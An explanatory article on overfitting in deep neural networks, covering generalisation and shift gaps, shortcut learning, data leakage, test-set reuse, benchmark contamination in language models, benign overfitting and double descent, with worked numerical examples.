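# Overfitting in deep neural networks: how to detect it and how regularisation reduces it

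## What overfitting is

A model overfits when it fits features of its training data that do not hold in new data, and so performs worse on new data. Any method that learns from examples can overfit, from a straight line fitted to a few measurements to a language model with billions of adjustable numbers. Deep neural networks are especially prone to overfitting because most are overparameterised, meaning that they have more adjustable numbers than they need to fit their training data perfectly. Much of the routine work in training them is measuring overfitting and applying regularisers, which are changes to training meant to lower error on new data rather than on the training data.

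### How a network learns from examples

A neural network is a calculation that turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each of a thousand labels. The calculation runs through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them to improve the output.

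The search needs a score, the loss, which is high when the output is far from the correct answer. For classification the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A network that gives the correct label 90% has a loss of about 0.11 on that example; at 1% the loss is about 4.6. At each step the training program takes a small batch of examples and computes the gradient, which describes how the loss on the batch would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

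new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. With 50,000 images and batches of 100, an epoch takes 500 steps, and a run may last a hundred epochs or more.

Any change that lowers the loss on the training examples counts as progress under this rule. The shape of a cat's ears lowers it, and so does a smudge that happens to sit on one particular cat photograph. Training error therefore cannot show whether a network will work on new photographs, and practitioners hold some data back. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh describe the usual division:

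- the training set, for fitting the weights;
- the validation set, for comparing variants of the network and choosing settings;
- the test set, for estimating how well the chosen network will do, with no further choices afterwards.

Some papers, such as *Forget Me Not* (2025), use "test set" and "validation set" to mean the same thing, so it is worth checking whether a published test score comes from data that also guided choices about the model.

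### Too little fit and too much

Underfitting is the opposite fault, in which the network misses real structure and does badly on both the training data and new data. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) traces both faults to a mismatch between the model's capacity and the process that produced the data. Its example uses points from a sine curve with random noise added. A low-degree polynomial cannot bend enough to follow the curve, while a high-degree one passes close to every point, fitting the noise, and swings away from the true curve between points. A ninth-degree polynomial has ten coefficients, so it can pass exactly through any ten points with different x-values, even if they have no pattern.

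A neural network can go from underfitting to overfitting within a single training run. Early on, error falls on both the training and validation data. Later, the training error may keep falling while the validation error starts to rise, which is the textbook sign of overfitting.

Definitions of overfitting vary in the literature. *What is overfitting?* (2021), a short philosophical abstract, separates two concepts that researchers often mix. The first is the gap between training error and test error. The second is needless complexity, where a model overfits if a simpler one would have done better on new data. A model can have a wide gap without being needlessly complex. For example, a large network with 0% training error and 5% test error has a wider gap than a small one with 6% and 7%, but its test error is lower.

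Theorists who write about "benign overfitting" use "overfitting" in another sense, to mean interpolation, which is fitting the training set perfectly, noise included. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) fairly objects that overfitting cannot be benign, because the ordinary meaning of the word already includes harm. A perfect fit is overfitting only if performance on new data suffers, and in large networks it often does not.

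### Two failures under one name

People commonly use "overfitting" for two failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

The network may fit accidents of the sample, such as a wrong label or the quirks of a single image, which don't carry over even to new examples from the same source. The extreme case is memorisation, where the network gets a training example right only because that example was in the training set. A standard image network has enough capacity to fit all of ImageNet, more than a million photographs, with the labels shuffled at random, an experiment that *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) repeats. Memorising wrong labels can also do harm. As networks in *Forget Me Not* memorised the many wrong labels in their training data, they began to misclassify test images that they had earlier got right.

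Alternatively, the network may learn a real regularity that holds only in the population the data came from. Training data come from particular sources, such as certain hospitals, cameras or years. New data from the same source will show the same regularity, so the network does well on an ordinary test but fails on data from other sources. The data can cause this failure in two ways.

Data are biased when an irrelevant feature is correlated with the label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. A shortcut is a feature like this, which predicts the label in the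 training data but not in the data the model is used on.

The same researchers built a toy version by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers varied the positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use location and ignore shape. The network could not have learned from the training pictures that this was wrong, because shape, location and even the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all gave the right answer.

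Narrow data lack whole kinds of cases. For example, data from a hospital that treats only adults cannot determine how to read children's scans. Zhao (2026) gives a short proof in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory. Two possible worlds could have the same correct labels for every adult scan and opposite labels for every child's scan. Both would produce the same training data, so a learner must produce the same network in both, and that network would misread each child's scan in one world or the other. No training method can avoid this without an assumption, or some data, about children.

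Geirhos and colleagues use "overfitting" only for learning chance patterns in the training sample, and treat shortcuts as a separate matter. Using the word for both is common, and does no harm as long as the two failures are measured separately. A test set split at random from the original data reveals the fitting of chance patterns, but not failures caused by bias or narrowness in the data, because it has the same bias and the same missing cases.

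### Adding up the error

Three definitions turn this distinction into arithmetic. Error here means the share of cases the network gets wrong.

- The generalisation gap is the error on new data from the same source as the training data, minus the training error.
- Distribution shift is a difference between the source of the training data and the source of the data a network meets in use. Data from the changed source are out-of-distribution.
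- The shift gap is the error on out-of-distribution data, minus the error on new data from the training source.

It follows that

error in use = training error + generalisation gap + shift gap

This is an identity because the error on new data from the training source is added once and subtracted once.

In an invented example, a hospital trains a network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, and a clinic in another town will use it. The network misreads 1% of the training scans, 8% of new scans from the same hospital and 23% of the clinic's scans. The generalisation gap is the 7-point difference between the first two error rates, and the shift gap is the 15-point difference between the last two. A team that tested the network only on the hospital's scans would expect an 8% error rate at the clinic.

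The obvious response is to collect more scans from the hospital. Researchers usually model the error as a power law in the number of examples, with an exponent that sets how fast the error falls and a floor called the irreducible loss. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) sets out the notation. Suppose the generalisation gap here follows such a law with an exponent of one half and no floor, so that four times the data halves the gap, and nothing else changes. The table continues the invented example.

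| Scans from the hospital | Training error | Generalisation gap | Shift gap | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 7% | 15% | 23% |
| 40,000 | 1% | 3.5% | 15% | 19.5% |
| 160,000 | 1% | 1.75% | 15% | 17.75% |

Using sixteen times as much data has cut the error in use by about a quarter, and no amount of further data from the hospital would bring that error below 16%.

A toy model in Zhao's monograph shows why the shift gap can stay the same when more data from the source is added. Each case has a core feature, which always determines the label, and a spurious feature, which agrees with the label with a probability that depends on where the case comes from. Suppose that probability is 100% at the source and 60% in use. A network that uses only the spurious feature then makes no errors on source data, old or new, so its generalisation gap is zero, but it is wrong 40% of the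 time in use. A million more examples from the source would not correct it, because the spurious feature would agree with the label in all of them.

The proof about missing cases applies only when the source has none of them, which is seldom true of real data. More data from the same source can therefore sometimes help with shift. If a few of the hospital's patients are children, a larger sample will contain more of them. Still, Geirhos and colleagues judge that scaling up a dataset by orders of magnitude does not remove shortcuts, since systematic biases survive in very large collections. A modest number of scans from other hospitals may help more than a great many from the first.

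What else would help depends on what has changed. Zhao lists several common cases:

- under covariate shift the inputs change while the rule linking input to label stays the same, as when the clinic's patients are older;
- under label shift the labels change in frequency, as when pneumonia is more common at the clinic but looks the same on a scan;
- under concept shift the rule itself changes, as when the clinic's doctors apply a stricter definition of the disease;
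- under subpopulation shift the same groups of patients appear in different proportions.

Zhao's warning is that these names guarantee nothing. Someone has to check that the part supposed to be stable really is.

The terms are not independent. For example, a regulariser may raise the training error from 1% to 3% and cut the generalisation gap from 7 points to 4, which lowers the total error by one point. The shift gap can be negative if the cases met in use are easier. The quantities describe whole populations, so a finite test set can only estimate them. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) stress this last point in *Mathematics of Data Science*, because treating test error as the true error hides noise in the test set and the effects of reusing it.

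The term "generalization gap" can also mislead, because *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses it for the difference in expected loss between two data sources, which is a shift gap.

### The classical picture: bias and variance

The older account of overfitting comes from statistics and concerns bias and variance. Bandeira and colleagues show that if we draw many training sets from the same source and fit a model to each, the expected squared error of the prediction at any given input is bias² + variance + irreducible noise. Bias here is the distance between the average prediction and the truth, not bias in the data. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one training set to the next. A model that is too simple has high bias and underfits, while one that is too flexible fits the noise in its own sample, has high variance and overfits. Ridge regression,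 which adds a penalty on large coefficients to an ordinary linear fit, shows the trade-off directly, since a stronger penalty raises the bias and lowers the variance. On this view, the best model lies at the bottom of a U-shaped curve of error against complexity. Large neural networks do not always follow this curve. Opperman, Bosman and Malan (2026) describe in *Regularisation in neural networks* how error on new data can rise as a network approaches the size at which it just fits the training set perfectly, and then fall again as the network grows further.

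### The main regularisers

Opperman and colleagues sort regularisers by whether they act on the data, the architecture, the training procedure or the loss function. In their tests on ten datasets, regularisation often made results worse, so none of the regularisers below can be assumed to help.

- Data augmentation: training on altered copies of examples, such as mirrored photographs, whose correct labels are known.
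- Weight decay: shrinking every weight slightly towards zero at each training step.
- Early stopping: ending training when validation performance stops improving.
- Dropout: setting randomly chosen activations, the numbers that pass between layers, to zero during training.
- Label smoothing: training towards "almost certainly a cat" in place of "certainly a cat".
- Ensembles: averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks.
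- Weight averaging: combining the weights from several points in training into one network.
- Flat-minimum methods: steering training towards weights that can change a little without much rise in the loss.
- Pre-training: starting from weights that already fit a larger, related body of data.

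## Splitting the data and measuring the gap

To measure the generalisation gap, a team needs examples that it did not use to fit the weights or choose the settings. The procedure has five steps.

1. Decide what will be new when the network is in use, such as a patient, a hospital, a document or a date. Put each whole unit into the training, validation or test set.
2. Look for near-duplicates that have landed in different sets, and remove them.
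3. Compute anything that depends on the data, such as the average used to fill in missing values, from the training set alone. Make augmented copies only after the split.
4. Fit the weights on the training set and compare settings on the validation set.
5. Run the chosen network on the test set once, and report the score with its margin of error.

The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. The training error is measured by running the finished network over the training set again with dropout and augmentation switched off. The figure that software prints during training is usually an average over an epoch in which the weights were still changing, so it can overstate the training error.

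### Split by the unit that will be new

Splitting the data incorrectly can inflate test accuracy. A brain MRI scan is a three-dimensional image, and researchers often cut it into flat slices so that each person supplies many training images. If they then split the slices at random, slices from the same brain can end up in both the training and test sets. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, trained three networks to tell patients with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people, and compared splitting by slice with splitting by person. Splitting by slice raised test accuracy by 25 to 55 percentage points, depending on the network and the dataset. For one network trained on 200 people, accuracy rose from 66% to 97%.

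They also repeated the experiment with each person labelled "patient" or "healthy" at random. Accuracy was about 50%, the level expected by chance, with a split by person, and about 95% with a split by slice. A network can reach 95% on random labels only by recognising individual brains.

EEG recordings, which track electrical activity at the scalp, have the same problem when researchers cut them into short segments. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, trained a network to separate people with Alzheimer's dementia from people who reported memory trouble but had no measured impairment. It scored 99.8% when the data were split by segment and 53.0% when they were split by person, which is indistinguishable from guessing. A second network, which looked for epileptic seizures, dropped from 79.1% to 65.1%. The drop was smaller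 because each patient had segments from both classes, so recognising the patient did not reveal a segment's class.

Studies often make the mistake of putting data from the same person in both the training and test sets. Of 63 published EEG studies that Brookshire and colleagues checked, only 17 clearly avoided it. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of networks that read dental X-rays, could confirm a split by patient in only four of 16 publications.

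The right unit for splitting the data depends on how the network will be used. A split by scan is correct if the network will only read new scans from patients in its training set. A network that forecasts needs test data from after the training period. If a network will be used at other hospitals, the test set needs hospitals that are absent from the training data. Testing on them measures the shift gap, which later sections cover.

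With only a few dozen patients, any single test set is too small to give a reliable estimate of performance. Cross-validation divides the patients into, say, five groups and trains five times, each time holding out a different group for testing. The settings still have to be chosen using only patients outside the test group, so each round needs its own inner split for tuning.

### Near-duplicates and other leaks

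Leakage occurs when a network gets information in training that it would not have in use. Duplicate images shared between the training and test sets are a simple case, and exact file matching misses most of them. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) looked for duplicates in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs with 10,000 test images each. They trained a small network on the training images and used the values in one of its last layers to describe each picture. For every test image, they found the training image with the closest description. A person then looked through the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 in a row were plainly different.

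This search found 286 CIFAR-10 test images and 891 CIFAR-100 test images with a duplicate in the training set, mostly the same shot with a shift in colour, position or scale. A standard network, ResNet-110, misclassified 2.9% of the duplicated CIFAR-100 images, compared with 26.1% of the whole test set. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images, the error of six networks rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The networks' ranking by error barely changed.

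Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gathered reports of leakage from 17 scientific fields, affecting 329 papers. They regard this as a lower bound, since most of the reviews they drew on had read the papers without checking the code. Besides duplicates, shared patients and test data older than the training data, their list includes:

- preprocessing on all the data, for example copying rare cases to balance the classes before splitting, which puts copies on both sides;
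- choosing input features by how well they predict the label across the whole dataset, test set included;
- features that give the answer away, as when a model that predicts high blood pressure can see whether the patient takes drugs for it;
- an unrepresentative test set, such as one for autism diagnosis that leaves out the borderline cases.

Their case study was civil war prediction, where several papers reported that complex models clearly beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Every one of those results depended on leakage. In one paper, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. With the errors corrected, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression.

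### Reading the curves

Learning curves plot loss and accuracy on the training and validation sets after each epoch. The term can also mean a plot of error against the amount of training data. Four patterns in the per-epoch curves are useful to recognise.

| Pattern | Training set | Validation set | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underfitting | Poor | About as poor | Longer training, a larger network, weaker regularisers |
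| Growing gap | Keeps improving | Loss and accuracy both stall or get worse | More data, stronger regularisers |
| Overconfidence | Loss keeps falling | Loss rises, accuracy holds | Decide whether the probabilities matter |
| Leakage | Good | Nearly as good | Check the split |

A widening gap is no reason to stop training while the validation score is still improving. A rise in validation error can also be temporary. Opperman and colleagues describe large networks whose error on new data rises during training, then falls again after many more epochs.

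The overconfidence pattern puzzles many people because the two validation curves seem inconsistent. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (Erkek, Balci and Halay, 2026) gives an example from a small network, with 5,000 images held out for validation.

| Epochs completed | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
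| 3 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 66.9% |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 73.7% |
| 7 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 74.8% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 1.13 | 73.6% |

Between the seventh and tenth epochs, the validation loss rose by almost half, while accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points, which is about the margin of error for a single accuracy score on 5,000 images.

As *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) points out, a network classifies an example correctly as soon as the right label has the highest probability, but the loss keeps falling until that probability reaches 100%. Once the network gets nearly all the training examples right, further training can still lower the loss by making the network more confident, partly by enlarging its weights. The network also becomes more confident on new examples, including those it gets wrong.

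Suppose a network classifies 75 of 100 validation examples correctly. At first it assigns 80% probability to each label it chooses, and when that label is wrong, it assigns 10% to the correct one. The average loss is 0.75 × 0.22 + 0.25 × 2.30 = 0.74. Later it chooses the same label for every example but assigns it 99% probability, and when that label is wrong, it assigns 1% to the correct one. Accuracy is still 75%, but the average loss has risen to 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 4.61 = 1.16.

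Accuracy sometimes improves while the loss gets worse. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, and its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test loss was rising. Accuracy is the curve to follow if only the chosen label matters, but the rising loss is a real problem if someone will act on the probabilities, for instance by sending uncertain scans to a doctor. A simple fix that worked well in most of their tests is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number fitted on the validation set. This makes the probabilities less extreme without changing the chosen labels.

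Leakage is harder to see because the curves look good. In the EEG experiment with the faulty split, test accuracy came close to its maximum within 15 epochs and stayed there. A good check, based on the random-label experiment of Yagis and colleagues, is to give each patient a random label, retrain, and see whether validation accuracy beats chance. The labels have to be shuffled by patient, because if each slice gets its own random label, recognising the patient no longer helps the model and the leak stays hidden. The check also misses features that reveal the true label, since shuffling breaks their link to it. Finding those takes someone who knows where each input came from.

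### How much a score can be trusted

A test score is an estimate from a sample. If the true accuracy is p and the test set has n independent examples, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. At 90% accuracy on 1,000 examples, the standard error is 0.95 points and the interval is about ±1.9 points. A network that scores 91% may therefore be no better than one that scores 90%.

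This holds only if the examples are independent. A thousand slices from 20 patients carry much less information than one slice from each of a thousand patients, so the interval should reflect the number of patients.

Choosing the setting with the best validation score biases that score upwards. Suppose 20 settings are all exactly 90% accurate and the errors in their measured scores are independent. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so with 1,000 validation examples the chosen setting will look about 1.8 percentage points better than it is. Measuring its accuracy on an untouched test set removes this bias.

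| Examples | 95% interval at 90% accuracy | Flattery of the best of 20 equal settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | 1.8 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.6 points | 0.6 points |
| 100,000 | ±0.2 points | 0.2 points |

Models trained with different hyperparameter settings tend to fail on the same hard examples, so their errors are not independent, and the best validation score overstates performance by less than it would if they were. If the scores have a correlation of 0.75, the overstatement is half as large as in the independent case.

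Testing two networks on the same examples makes them easier to compare, because only the examples on which they disagree affect the difference in their scores. If only network A is right on 40 of 1,000 examples and only network B is right on 25, A leads by 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about √65/1,000, or 0.8 points. The 95% interval for the lead runs from roughly zero to 3 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give a margin of ±2.6 points instead of ±1.6.

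Training adds a further source of variation. The random seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the batches, and the same settings with another seed give a different network with a different score. Erkek and colleagues recommend repeating each configuration over several seeds and reporting the mean and standard deviation. The number of runs depends on how the difference of interest compares with the standard deviation across seeds. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about:

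- 6 runs if the difference is twice the standard deviation;
- 17 runs if the two are equal;
- 64 runs if the difference is half the standard deviation.

With three runs each, as is common, only differences of at least about three standard deviations will show up reliably. A sensible plan is to run the baseline about five times, calculate its standard deviation, and then decide whether the improvement sought is worth the computing time. Running more seeds does not reduce the error from a small test set.

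### What happened to test sets that everyone reused

Thousands of researchers had chosen their designs by scores on the same test images, so by this reasoning public benchmarks should have become unreliable years ago. Two studies from 2019, with several authors in common, tested whether they had.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original collection procedures as closely as they could. They took 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 from its original source and 10,000 for ImageNet from Flickr, and for ImageNet they again paid crowd workers to confirm the labels. Every network they tested was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

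The newest networks lost the least accuracy on the new test sets. If reusing the old test sets had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, because they came after the longest run of tuning. The best CIFAR-10 network fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method that did not use deep learning fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The ranking of models hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

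Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop to slightly harder images. They built three versions of the new ImageNet set, all with correct labels, which differed in how often crowd workers had picked each image as an example of its class. Compared with the original set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version most like it in this respect and 2.1 points higher on the version with the most frequently picked images. Most of the drop is therefore a shift gap. They could not rule out that reusing the old test set had added the same fixed amount to every network's drop. Checking that would require a new test set drawn at random from the same pool as the old one, but theirs was collected separately.

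Competitions on the website Kaggle avoid that difficulty. Kaggle divides each test set at random into a public part, which gives entrants a running score, and a private part, which decides the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores across 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 entries. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was mostly within 2 points, and either score was equally likely to be higher. Among the top tenth of entries in the largest competitions, the two scores differed by about a point at most. The five competitions with bigger differences each had a very small test set or a split that was not properly random. One had about 4,000 test examples from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set that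 many people will reuse.

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) records that these findings still surprise people in the field. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is more pessimistic about public leaderboards, but part of its evidence comes from competitions selected for having the largest differences, which cannot show how common such differences are. The arithmetic above partly explains the encouraging findings, since large test sets and similar networks both reduce how much scores overstate performance.

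Small test sets lack this protection. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, an abstract puzzle competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same private set of 100 tasks by 2024. If 10,000 entries each had a true success rate of 50% and independent errors, the best would score nearly 70% by chance. Real entries resemble one another, so the actual bias must be smaller, but the organisers acknowledged the risk of it.

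### Test questions in the training data

The problem is more direct for language models because their developers train them on text and code from the public internet, which also contains many benchmarks and their answers. This is called contamination, and it is the duplicate problem at a scale where nobody can check the pairs by eye.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code and writes a fix, which must pass a set of hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a two-part audit.

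To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the task description for at least some tasks. Google's model did so from a task's ID alone, including the line numbers of the change.

In the other part, experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed. They judged 59.4% to have serious faults, most often tests that reject correct solutions. One task's tests require a function name that the description never mentions. A programmer could hardly guess the name, but a model that has seen the original fix can supply it, so such faults increase the advantage a model gains from contamination.

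About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If a model could pass these only by having seen the answers, an uncontaminated model could score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI does not estimate how much of that score came from contamination. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because they let incomplete fixes through. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

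To keep test questions out of the training data, anyone training a language model can search the training text for the questions and their answers, including reworded copies, and remove them. They can also prefer test questions written after the training text was collected, or written privately and never published. A benchmark's makers can help by password-protecting the files and including a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find the files and filter them out of their training data.

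## Deciding whether a perfect fit to the training data does harm

A network that fits its training data perfectly may do very well on new data or no better than chance, so a training accuracy of 100% is not in itself a sign of overfitting.

### Fitting random labels

The best evidence comes from an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained the same networks with the same settings on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, first with the true labels and then with every training label replaced by a random one. Random labels have no connection to the pictures, so a network can fit them only by memorising them.

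A small version of Inception, an image network with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy on both true and random labels. With no regulariser, its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Fitting the random labels took longer, but only by a small constant factor. The networks could also fit images made of random noise, and began to do so sooner than with real photographs, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same class do. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

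Capacity alone cannot explain why networks generalise. In the classical theory, a network that cannot fit arbitrary labels has a small generalisation gap. Inception could fit arbitrary labels, yet its gap was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Size, architecture and training settings were the same in both runs, so they cannot explain the difference without reference to the data.

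The experiment shows that a network can memorise most of its examples, but not that it does so when the labels are true. It does not rule out finer measures that depend on the weights a network actually reaches. Networks trained on random labels also do more than memorise. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) that the first layer still picks up the main patterns of variation in the images. In some of their settings, networks first trained on random labels then learned a fresh set of images faster, although their final accuracy on true labels was lower.

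Zhang and colleagues also tested cases between fully correct and fully random labels by giving each image a random label with a fixed probability. The networks fitted the training set perfectly every time, but test error rose steadily to 90% as the share of random labels increased. A perfect fit therefore did more harm when the labels were noisier.

### What regularisers added

Zhang and colleagues trained several networks on the true labels, with weight decay and random cropping (a form of data augmentation) switched on or off.

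| Network | Random cropping | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | no | no | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception | no | yes | 100% | 86.03% |
| Inception | yes | no | 100% | 89.31% |
| Inception | yes | yes | 100% | 89.05% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | no | no | 100% | 82.00% |
| AlexNet | no | no | 100% | 76.07% |
| AlexNet | yes | yes | 99.90% | 81.22% |
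| Fully connected, three hidden layers | no | no | 100% | 52.39% |

Training accuracy is almost the same in every row, while test accuracy ranges from 52% to 89%. Architecture accounts for most of that range. On Inception, cropping raised test accuracy by 3.6 points, while weight decay alone raised it by 0.3, which is within the margin of error for 10,000 test images. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network for each batch, added nearly 4 points.

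Regularisers improved test accuracy much more on ImageNet. It was 59.80% with no regulariser, 67.18% with weight decay alone, 72.95% with augmentation alone and 77.84% with augmentation, weight decay and dropout together. The network with all three had a training accuracy of 92.18%, compared with 99.53% for the network with none. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularisers are neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. They are still worth using, since the three together raised test accuracy by 18 points.

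### How a perfect fit can be harmless

An invented regression problem shows how a model can fit noise exactly and still predict well. Each of 100 training examples has one real feature, equal to +1 or −1, and a target equal to that feature plus random noise with a variance of 1. The noise is unpredictable, so no model can have an expected squared error below 1 on new examples. Each example also has random weak features unrelated to the target, whose variances add up to 1 however many there are.

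When there are more features than examples, many different sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. The calculation uses the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. Zhang and colleagues show that gradient descent reaches this solution by itself in a linear model whose weights all start at zero.

| Weak features | Training error | Error on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
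| 50 | 0.49 | 2.06 |
| 90 | 0.09 | 12.4 |
| 110 | 0 | 11.0 |
| 200 | 0 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.12 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1.02 |

With 10,000 weak features, the model fits all the noise and does almost as well as the model that uses only the real feature. To fit the noise in one training example, it adds weights proportional to that example's weak features. These weights reproduce the noise exactly on that example, but only about 1/√10,000, or a hundredth, of it on a new example, whose weak features are unrelated. On the new example, the contributions from all 100 training examples have random signs and add up to about √100 × 1/100, or a tenth of the noise's typical size, which is 1% of its variance. The other 1% in the bottom row comes from estimating the real feature's weight from 100 noisy examples, and the model in the top row has the same error.

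This works only if there are far more weak features than examples and the weak features' total variance is small compared with the number of examples. If the variances of the 10,000 weak features added up to 100 instead of 1, the model would use them to fit part of the signal as well. The weight on the real feature would drop to about half its correct value, and the error on new examples would be about 1.26. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Benign overfitting in linear regression*, proved general conditions of this kind for linear models.

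The example also shows that a large generalisation gap can be harmless. In the bottom row the gap is 1.02, yet the model is nearly as good as any model could be. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) show in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that the same holds for classification. If the best possible classifier is wrong on 10% of new examples because the labels are noisy, a network with zero training error must have a gap of at least 10 percentage points, however much data it was trained on.

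It is much less clear whether deep networks meet such conditions on a given dataset. One popular account is that training picks out the simplest of the networks that fit the data perfectly, and that simple networks generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the second claim. Classical theory has a theorem linking the simplicity of a whole class of models to a small generalisation gap, but they know of no comparable theorem for a single model, whose simplicity also depends on the language used to describe it. Calling the chosen network simple therefore does not explain why it should work on new data.

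An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the objection. The team fitted a linear model exactly to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and chose the solution with the smallest weights. Preprocessing the images raised the size of those weights from about 220 to 390, so the model became less simple by this measure, but its test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%. A preference for simple solutions may work for photographs but fail on other data, so experience with image benchmarks is weak evidence that a perfect fit will be harmless on, say, tables of hospital records.

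### Double descent and the interpolation threshold

In the table above, the error on new examples rises as the model grows, then falls again once the fit is perfect, a pattern researchers call double descent. The peak is near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit its training set. With 110 weak features for 100 examples, the model has few ways to fit the noise, and even the smallest solution needs large weights that distort predictions on new examples. With thousands of features, it can spread the noise over many tiny weights.

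Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same pattern in deep networks. They trained image classifiers of many widths on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels made random. As the networks widened, test error fell, rose to a peak around the width at which training error first came close to zero, and then fell again. The peak grew with label noise. With the original labels, the curve only flattened around that width on CIFAR-10, but it still peaked on CIFAR-100.

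They placed the threshold where the number of training examples roughly equals the number that the training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Changing either number can move a network towards the peak in test error or away from it. For some sizes of translation model, training on 18,000 sentence pairs gave worse test results than training on 4,000, because the larger set brought the model closer to its threshold. Longer training raises the number of examples a network can fit, so a single network can also pass through the peak during training. Its test error then falls, rises while it fits the wrong labels, and falls again. This is a problem for early stopping, which might end the run during the rise.

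Double descent is less general than it first seemed. It had also appeared in methods other than deep learning, but Sterkenburg and colleagues cite later work in which a better measure of model size restored the classical U-shaped curve for some of them, such as decision trees. That criticism does not cover deep learning.

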